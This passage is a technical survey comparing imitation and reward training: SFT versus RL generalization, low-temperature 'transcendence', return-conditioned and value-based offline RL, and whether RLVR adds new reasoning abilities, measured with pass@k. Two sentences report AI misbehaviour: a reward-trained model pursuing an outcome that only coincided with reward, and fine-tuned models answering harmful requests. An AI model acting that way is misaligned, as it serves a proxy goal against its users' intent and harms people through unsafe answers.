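These errors have different remedies from self-delusion. Predicting the expert more accurately reduces compounding errors, and a clone that always matched the expert would never leave the expert's situations. Better predictions do not remove self-delusion, because it comes from facts missing from the records. In causal confusion, the relevant facts are visible, so more demonstrations help if they include enough moments when the misleading clue and the right one disagree, such as the instant before the brake light comes on.

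### Changed rules and new surroundings

A model trained on reward makes mistakes during training and learns from their results, so it should recover better within the training task. Whether it also copes better when the task changes is a separate question. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested this with a Llama model that reads text and images. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RL is reinforcement learning.)

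In the card game, the model combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the color of the cards or moved the navigation task from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model, and in the rule tests they used the same amount of computing power.

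| Change at test time | Before further training | After supervised training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The direction-word rows show the share of correct steps, and the card rows show the share of games solved. Every score rose with reward training and fell with supervised training, although the gains on new card values were small. The reward-trained model could also try again after a checking program responded to its answers. With ten attempts, training raised the score on new card values by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 with one attempt, so the reward doesn't explain the whole difference between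 the two training methods.

### How much depends on the supervised data

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent seems to come more from the model ignoring the new instructions than from a loss of navigation skill. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found evidence of this in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use numbers instead. The supervised Qwen model solved none of these puzzles. When the prompt specified numbers but the program still accepted only the old words, the model solved 93 percent.

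The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the model could ignore them without doing worse in training. As in causal confusion, the data did not vary enough for the model to learn which inputs matter. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the four move names with random words in each example and gave the words' meanings in the prompt. They also tried training on written reasoning instead of bare answers. The table gives the share of puzzles that the Qwen model solved.

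| Training | Original task | Moves named by numbers | Moves named by arbitrary symbols | Larger grid and second box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| Reward | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the renaming problem but did not help with harder puzzles, whereas reasoning examples did help with them. The last two rows overstate the advantage of supervised training, because the results include no reward-trained model with varied prompts. It is fairer to compare reward training with supervised training that uses reasoning examples but not varied prompts, and in that comparison each method does better on some changes. Reward training also did better in one version of the card game, where a Llama model had to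 use five cards instead of four. The reward-trained model solved 37 percent, and the best supervised model solved 23 percent.

The reasoning examples, from which wrong answers were removed, came from a model that had been trained on reward for each task. The results therefore show that training with a prediction loss can pass on robust behavior, but not that human demonstrations would do the same.

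The amount of data also matters. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reward training raised its average score on those other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other tasks. However, reward training had generated eight answers per problem. When the supervised model was trained on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reward run had produced, it came close to the reward-trained model. Adding incorrect answers to match the run's full total of about 138,000 answers closed the remaining gap, possibly because wrong answers often contain sound intermediate steps.

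The best supervised model did better than the reward-trained one, but 90 percent of its training examples came from a model trained on reward. As in the forgetting experiments, training on answers close to what the model would write itself worked better than training only on answers from a stronger model.

Some comparisons also stop supervised training too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematical solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere. With more passes, its scores on several other tasks fell at first, then rose above their starting level. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on difficult science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming. Weaker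 models trained on the same data gained little or got worse, and often learned only to write longer answers. Safety also declined, because the trained models' reasoning sometimes led them to answer harmful requests.

### Where reward training also fails

Robots provide a more direct test of recovery, because a slightly wrong movement changes the situations they face next. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares the two methods on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Reward training helped substantially when test conditions changed how the robot had to carry out the task, and moderately when they changed the meaning of the instructions. The two methods were about equal when only the visual appearance changed. This pattern fits the theory of compounding errors, since practice teaches a robot to recover from its own errors but needn't teach it to recognize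 unfamiliar scenes. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online training takes far more resources than supervised training.

Reward training also depends on the starting model because, like retraining on successes, it cannot teach behavior that the model almost never tries. In the card game, Chu and colleagues found that reward training failed completely on the original Llama model, which gave long, rambling answers that the checking program could not score. It also failed on a model that had received too much supervised training and kept applying the old card values.

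Gains from reward training may not carry over to a new environment. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that reward-trained language-model agents handled tasks of different difficulty well in a familiar environment, but their gains were less reliable in unseen environments, where the background knowledge, observations and available actions all changed. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) finds that both supervised and reward-trained agents get worse at using software tools when the environment changes. The supervised agents overfit to recorded sequences and particular names, while the reward-trained agents failed in other ways. A reward-trained model may also stay competent in a new setting but pursue an outcome that only happened to coincide with reward during training.

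## Whether a predictor can do better than its data

In situations that its data cover well, an accurate clone should do about as well as the people or programs it copies. Whether it can do better depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a survey logs the same number of trips by each of three drivers, who average 20, 24 and 28 minutes, and the fastest trip took 15. A model that averages 22 minutes beats the average driver, and one that averages 18 also beats the best driver. To beat the best recorded trajectory, a model would have to average less than 15 minutes, which may be impossible for any policy if that trip was fast because traffic was light.

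A perfect clone that sees everything the drivers saw matches the drivers' combined average of 24 minutes. Engineers can improve on this by changing how they sample actions from the model's predictions, using the recorded returns, or estimating the value of each action.

### Averaging out mistakes

A clone usually gives a probability for each action, and a program then draws an action from them. Before drawing, the program raises each probability to the power 1/temperature, where the temperature is an adjustable setting, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero makes the program choose the most likely action almost every time.

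Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a certain position 40 percent of the time and otherwise play a favorite mistake, which is different for each player. A clone trained equally on all three gives the best move a probability of 40 percent and each mistake 20 percent. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move as often as the players do. At 0.5 it does so 57 percent of the time, and near zero it almost always does. But if the players shared one favorite mistake, the clone would give that mistake a probability of 60 percent, and at a temperature near zero it would almost always play the mistake.

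*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean that a model does better than the best of the demonstrators who produced its data. It proves that a perfect clone cannot do this at a temperature of 1 if every demonstrator faces the same situations equally often, because the clone's expected reward is then the average of theirs. A low temperature works like a majority vote among the demonstrators. It can even let a model outperform a single demonstrator whose mistakes are random, since the vote is then among that person's own choices.

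Voting can even beat the best recorded trajectory. Suppose 1,000 students take a quiz with 100 questions, and each answers 90 percent correctly, with mistakes scattered at random. A given student has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of a perfect score, so the best score in the data is probably 98 or 99. A clone that always gives the most common answer scores 100. A game is harder than the quiz because a mistake changes what comes next, and the data may contain few of the positions that stronger play would reach.

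Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training transformers on human games from the website Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The models received the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish.

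At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 percent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that voting helps mainly by removing occasional blunders.

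Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In common positions, the recorded moves did vary less in the datasets with higher rating caps. But the three datasets also differ in strength of play, so the comparison doesn't show that lower variety caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

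### Demonstrators who know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study whether a model can outperform the experts it learns from by controlling what each expert knows. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about them, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on those paragraphs. When 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

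People often share misconceptions, which a vote would preserve. A model can still do better than each person it learned from if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 10 percent in the other's, and each wrote 90 percent of the text on their own field. On an even mix of questions, either expert gets 50 percent right. A clone gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, even at a temperature of 1. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that all demonstrators face the same situations equally often. The clone only matches the average accuracy of the recorded text, but that text is more accurate than either expert would be if they wrote equally about both fields.

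Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model could answer questions that no single expert could. One expert may know who founded a company, and another may know where that founder was born. A model that has learned to combine facts could name the birthplace of the company's founder. The data contain no example of the combined answer, so this depends on how the network generalizes. Abreu and colleagues argue that the model is more likely to succeed when learning a general rule for combining facts is simpler than memorizing every combination.

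### Selecting by return

Return labels let engineers favor good trajectories without knowing who produced them, and the resulting policy readily beats the average demonstrator. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared methods on nine robot datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots and mazes. They moved all the reward to the end of each episode. On a scale where an expert scores 100, plain cloning averaged 38.7, and cloning only the tenth of trajectories with the highest returns averaged 78.2. The Decision Transformer averaged 75.4, and CQL, the cautious value-based method, averaged 40.8.

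Filtered cloning's small lead over the Decision Transformer is well within the variation between runs. But the filtered clone was a simpler network with about half as many parameters, and it trained about three times as fast. When the researchers trained the Decision Transformer on only the filtered data, its average fell to 72.9, which suggests it had learned something from the poorer trajectories. To get this benefit, however, a return-conditioned model has to learn a more complicated function than a filtered clone does, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out.

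In a deterministic environment, exact return conditioning can only produce returns that appear in the data, so it can't do better from a given start than the best trajectory recorded from there. A model can exceed this limit only by stitching together pieces of several trajectories.

### Stitching

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, illustrate stitching with a shortest-path problem. Here is a version with two recorded trips from home to the office, both of which cross the same bridge:

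- Trip 1 takes a slow street to the bridge (20 minutes), then a direct road to the office (5 minutes), for a return of −25.
- Trip 2 takes a fast lane to the bridge (5 minutes), then a detour (40 minutes), for a return of −45.

The best route takes 10 minutes in total, using the fast lane and then the direct road. Some drivers in the data took the fast lane and others took the direct road, but none took both.

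A value-based method finds it by working backward. It estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterward:

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ recorded there. At the bridge, the direct road is worth −5 and the detour −40. At home, the fast lane is therefore worth −5 − 5 = −10, and the slow street −20 − 5 = −25. The method picks the fast lane and then the direct road. It doesn't matter that the driver who took the fast lane went on to take the detour, because the calculation uses all the data about the bridge, however the drivers got there.

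A return-conditioned model asked for −10 has no example of that return in its data. If the user asks for −25, the model takes the slow street, because only that choice led to −25. The remaining target at the bridge is −5, so the model takes the direct road and arrives after 25 minutes. If the user asks for −45, it repeats the 45-minute trip. The user could get the 10-minute route by asking for −45 at home and changing the request to −5 at the bridge, but they would have to know the route already.

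A plain clone that sees only its current location chooses at random at both places, so it takes the 10-minute route a quarter of the time. It averages 35 minutes, the same as the two recorded trips. Repeatedly retraining it on its fastest new trips would teach it the 10-minute route, but those trips would be new data.

A model that sees earlier states is less likely to stitch trajectories together by accident. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models on a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. Some recorded trajectories began at the point's starting position but missed the goal, and others reached it from elsewhere. A return-conditioned model that saw only the current state did almost as well as value-based methods, because following the usual behavior took it to states from which other trajectories reached the goal. The Decision Transformer failed because its input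 included the earlier states, and trajectories with that history never turned toward the goal. When the researchers added trajectories that headed in a wrong direction from the start, the simpler model failed too.

Yamagata and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first run CQL, then use its value estimates to correct the return labels before training a Decision Transformer. Working backward through each trajectory, they calculate the label of the previous step as

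previous reward + max(recorded return-to-go, estimated value of the current state).

In the example, the trip by the fast lane has a return-to-go of −40 at the bridge, but the value there is −5. Replacing −40 with −5 changes the trip's label at home from −45 to −10. A request for −10 at home now selects the fast lane, and the remaining target of −5 at the bridge selects the direct road.

The table gives some of their D4RL results. The mazes give a reward only at the goal, and the robot tasks give the total reward at the end of the episode.

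| Task | CQL | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
| Medium maze | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| Large maze | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 |
| Hopping robot | 23.3 | 57.3 | 50.7 |
| Walking robot, data of mixed quality | 3.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

CQL did best in the mazes, where it helps to stitch together parts of different trajectories. It did badly on the robots, where it had to carry a single reward back through a very long episode. Corrected labels helped in the mazes but not on the robots, and they made results worse on the walking robot because CQL had overestimated the values of most states.

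In another test in the same paper, the researchers removed a growing share of the best trajectories from a hopping-robot dataset and retrained the models. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory, while the Decision Transformer never did. With corrected labels, the Decision Transformer also beat the best remaining trajectory once 40 to 50 percent of the trajectories had been removed.

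Stitching requires trajectories that pass through the same state, which may rarely happen in text. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the state is all the text so far, every new word leads to a different state, so the possible dialogues form a tree whose branches never rejoin. The paper suggests that return conditioning and value-based methods should do about equally well on such problems. But a network may still treat two differently worded conversations as similar, so some of what it learns from one could apply to the other.

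### A simple task that needs billions of trajectories

Return conditioning can also need far too much data when the best trajectory is possible but rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example that amounts to a choice between two rooms. Each press of the correct button gives a reward of 1 in the good room and 0.5 in the poor room, and pressing a wrong button ends the rewards. The recorded players enter each room equally often, but they press the correct button 10 percent of the time in the good room and 50 percent in the poor one.

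Suppose a user asks for a return of 4. In the good room this takes four right presses in a row, with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. In the poor room it takes eight, with probability 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. Most players who earned 4 were therefore in the poor room, so the model goes there. Higher requests strengthen this preference until they exceed what the poor room can yield in the time available.

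If an episode has H steps, the poor room gives a total reward of at most about H/2. The model chooses the good room only when asked for more than H/2, but fewer than one player in 10^(H/2) scored that much. For 20 steps, finding one example would take on the order of ten billion trajectories. A value-based method only needs data on what each button does in each room. About one recorded trajectory in 20 starts with a right press in the good room, so a few dozen trajectories are usually enough.

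The same difficulty appeared when the researchers recorded a point moving at random around a goal, with a reward of 1 inside the goal and −1 in a ring around it. Trajectories that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so positive returns were very rare, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, these models did well, but a value-based method did better.

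### When cloning is the better choice

Stitching is an advantage only if the value estimates are good enough to use. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare worst-case limits on how far each method falls short of the best policy. Let S be the number of states, H the effective length of the task and N the number of recorded steps, and let no trajectory earn more than 1. A number C measures how well the data cover what the best policy does. It is 1 when the data come from that policy and grows when they underrepresent its actions. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the limits are:

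- cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- cautious value-based learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

The term (C − 1)H/2 does not shrink as N grows, so it expresses the ceiling on cloning mathematically. For example, it is 0.2 when C is 1.02 and H is 20. The limit for value-based learning, by contrast, falls to zero as N grows. With perfect expert data, however, C is 1 and the first term of the cloning limit is zero. If SH/N is then 0.01, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for the value-based method. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can beat cloning on perfect expert data by more than logarithmic factors.

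Value-based learning can outperform cloning even on nearly perfect data if only a few moments in the task demand a precise action. A robot crossing a large room can take many paths, but it has to steer carefully through the doorway. A value-based learner can tell from rewards that many actions in the open room are good enough, while a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices there too. Value-based learners can also learn from failures which actions to avoid. On three simulated grasping tasks, the value-based method CQL succeeded 86 to 92 percent of the time when trained on a noisy expert's attempts, while a clone trained on an equal amount of clean expert data succeeded 15 to 33 percent of the time.

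Getting these results took careful tuning. On the simplest grasping task with expert data, cloning succeeded 33 percent of the time, CQL with standard settings 23 percent, and tuned CQL 52 percent. In the larger of two mazes, cloning the expert succeeded 5 percent of the time, and CQL never succeeded, even after tuning.

In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found that cloning had a stronger advantage when people had controlled the robot. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks such as lifting a cube. The human data covered three tasks. The machine-generated data covered two and came from a reinforcement learning program at several stages of its training.

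| Source of the data | Cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 91.3% | 83.1% | 45.6% |
| The least skilled operators | 59.5% | 52.4% | 5.8% |
| Machine-generated | 57.2% | 88.2% | 30.0% |

Cloning did best even on demonstrations from the least skilled people, so its advantage didn't depend on expert data. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the human data were good enough to imitate but too scarce for the Decision Transformer. CQL also had to learn from rewards that came only at the end of each episode. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of random and good data, cloning's performance generally fell most, because it can't tell the two apart.

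The amount of data can change which method performs better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning could beat value-based methods on 25 human demonstrations of twirling a pen with a robot hand, but that value-based methods recovered with 5,000 expert trajectories. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) describes offline reinforcement learning as better suited to large datasets of uneven quality than to typical robot demonstrations, because successful demonstrations are easier to collect and select.

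Many value-based methods include a cloning term that keeps the model close to the recorded actions. This makes training more stable, but *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it can again limit the model to the quality of its data. If the recorded actions are poor, the cloning term keeps pulling the model toward them even after the value estimates point to better ones. The paper proposes gradually replacing the poor actions in the training data with better ones.

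### Learning from an engine's evaluations

A well-known chess model seems to be a predictor that plays far better than the people in its data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions from 10 million human games. Without searching through future moves, the model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

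However, the human games only supplied positions, and the model never learned to predict the human moves. For each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. The model learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. During play, a program runs the model on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

The model should therefore be compared with the engine, which it did not surpass. In a tournament between programs, the model was rated 2299 and the Stockfish version that labeled its data was rated 2711. Ruoss and colleagues write that the method is unlikely to do much better than the engine that provides the labels. Their results show that a network can learn a good approximation of a search program's judgments, but provide little evidence about what it could learn by imitating human play.

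The paper also includes a model trained by "behavioral cloning", but it copies Stockfish's best move, not the human player's. In a comparison of small models, it solved 65.7 percent of chess puzzles, while a model trained on Stockfish's evaluations solved 83.3 percent. The evaluations provide a label for every legal move instead of one per position, and a further test with equal amounts of data indicated that the extra labels account for most of the difference.

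### Where the ceiling holds

A model trained to predict actions cannot have a higher expected return than the average in its data if it predicts perfectly, samples at a temperature of 1, receives the same observations as the demonstrators, and starts from the same mix of situations. Sampling at a low temperature can raise its return above the best demonstrator's, but only if the right action is more common than any single mistake. Even among experts, a mistake can be more common than the right action if they were all taught the same error.

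In a deterministic environment, a model conditioned on exact returns can do no better than the best recorded trajectory from the same start. In a random environment, it may not even reach the return it was asked for, because the outcome also depends on luck. Value-based methods can outperform the best recorded trajectory if the data contains the useful steps and the trajectories overlap enough to connect them.

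These limits apply to a model that treats each situation and return separately. A neural network generalizes between similar situations and returns, so it may do better or worse than the exact calculation.

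## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects among existing ones

A reward-trained model learns from its own attempts, so the quality of recorded actions should not limit it. Programs that taught themselves Go surpassed the best human players this way. Language models, however, start reward training as base models that have already learned to imitate a vast amount of text. Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives them new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

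By late 2026, the evidence favored a position between these two views. Much of the measured gain comes from correct answers that the base model could already produce but rarely did. Yet *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that this cannot explain every gain, because models have also learned to combine skills in ways they had not practiced. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens and what it requires. Recent experiments suggest that a model can learn a rare behavior if it succeeds at it enough times during training, which standard methods often don't allow.

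### Pass@k

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model's benchmark score is its average over the problems. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At large k it measures what share of the problems the model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 2 percent of attempts. After reward training, it solves seven of them on 90 percent of attempts and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the reward-trained model solves an average of 63 percent of the problems, and the base model solves 2 percent. With 256 attempts, the reward-trained model solves 70 percent at least once, because more attempts don't help with the three it never solves, while the base model solves an average of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶,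 or 99.4 percent. The base model scores higher from 60 attempts onward.

To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number that are correct, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the sample are all wrong. With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

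### The crossover

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after reward training on mathematics. They also tested programming and problems with images, using starting models that already had some fine-tuning. The reward-trained models did better with a few attempts, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

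In one run, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
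| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses at k = 256 are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, and they did not appear on every benchmark. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six reward algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model at k = 256.

On a 30-problem contest, the base model solved 23 problems at least once and the reward-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. For two of the contest problems, the researchers also found that the trained model's answers were probable under the base model. In a sample of programming problems, however, the reward-trained model solved one that its starting model had not.

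By contrast, a Qwen model trained to predict reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts (k) tested. The stronger model can supply solutions the base model would not find, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly from reward.

### Lucky guesses

One objection to the crossover is that lucky guesses count as ability when k is large. Answers in the American contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 23 percent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64 percent chance in 1,024. Guessing also favors the base model because its answers are more varied, while a model that repeats one wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts.

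To check whether the models had guessed, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the reward-trained model for four of six. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore inflates some scores but is unlikely to explain the whole result.

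### Better sampling from the base model

If reward training mostly makes existing answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested this without training or answer checking. They raised the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which favors answers that were already likely.

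A low temperature does something similar, but one word at a time. Suppose opening A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it picks B 84 percent of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it picks A 61 percent of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

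No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the calculation. Their program writes part of an answer, then repeatedly picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It tends to keep versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. This method generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy.

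The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one final answer per problem. The reward training used only mathematics problems.

| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Science (GPQA) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, power sampling recovered 87 percent of the gain from reward training, and low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67 percent. Power sampling also kept the base model's high pass@k. Its largest lead over reward training was almost 60 points, in programming. That lead is weak evidence because it came from a Phi model whose reward training had barely improved its mathematics and had made its programming worse.

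Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reward training raised it to 84.4. The gain from power sampling was smaller than in the earlier result partly because ordinary sampling in this test already used a fairly low temperature. On 120 AIME problems, reward training raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, while power sampling gave no consistent improvement.

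The researchers then had the base model write the AIME answers, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed, they used the reward-trained model's choice. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, which is 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. When the researchers kept that opening but used the base model's first choice at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7 percent.

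The base model could evidently carry out most of a correct solution, but it did not reliably favor the right choice at a few points, and sharpening its existing preferences did not fix this. The mixed system also solved 67.5 percent of the problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the reward-trained model.

Studies of the models' internal workings are also divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that reward training changes what a model outputs without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in reward training but a clear link by the end.

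### Why rare answers stay rare

A policy gradient learns only from answers that the model samples. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training presents the problem 20 times with eight attempts each time. The chance of even one success is 1.6 percent. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, which here is the eight attempts made together. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

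Prediction training doesn't have this problem if someone supplies a correct answer. Suppose the model gives that answer probability p. As the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), change, expected reward has slope p(1 − p), while log p, which prediction training raises, has slope 1 − p. When p is 1 in 10,000, the slope for prediction training is 10,000 times as large. This helps explain why training on a stronger model's solutions can teach answers that reward training misses.

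Reward training can make rare correct answers rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the fall in pass@k mainly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training may settle on a wrong approach before the model samples a right one. A general loss of diversity also contributes. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) improved both pass@1 and pass@k with a penalty that preserves more of the starting model's diversity.

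Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the limit in a text game. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They trained small transformers to predict recorded games, varied how often those games showed a player switching to the hammer in time, and then trained the models on reward.

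When the records showed the switch in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 reward runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups with at least one win with the hammer, calculated from the base model before training. When about 35 such groups were expected, half the runs learned to switch. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each group has 16 attempts, reaching 35 takes about 2,200 groups in total. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The figure of 35 depends on the training settings and may not hold for large language models.

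The models also learned to take actions they had not tried. In one run, a model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from other obstacles to change tools after repeated failure. A model therefore needs to sample successes of the general skill, but not every answer that uses it.

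### Getting past the limit

Easier problems can supply the first successes. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so all eight attempts in a group of eight will almost always fail. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it solves the ten-step problem 35 percent of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can give a model abilities its base model lacks. Partial credit can also help. If each correct step before the first mistake earns a tenth of the reward, half the attempts earn something even at the original 50 percent accuracy, and the model can learn from the differences in reward between attempts.

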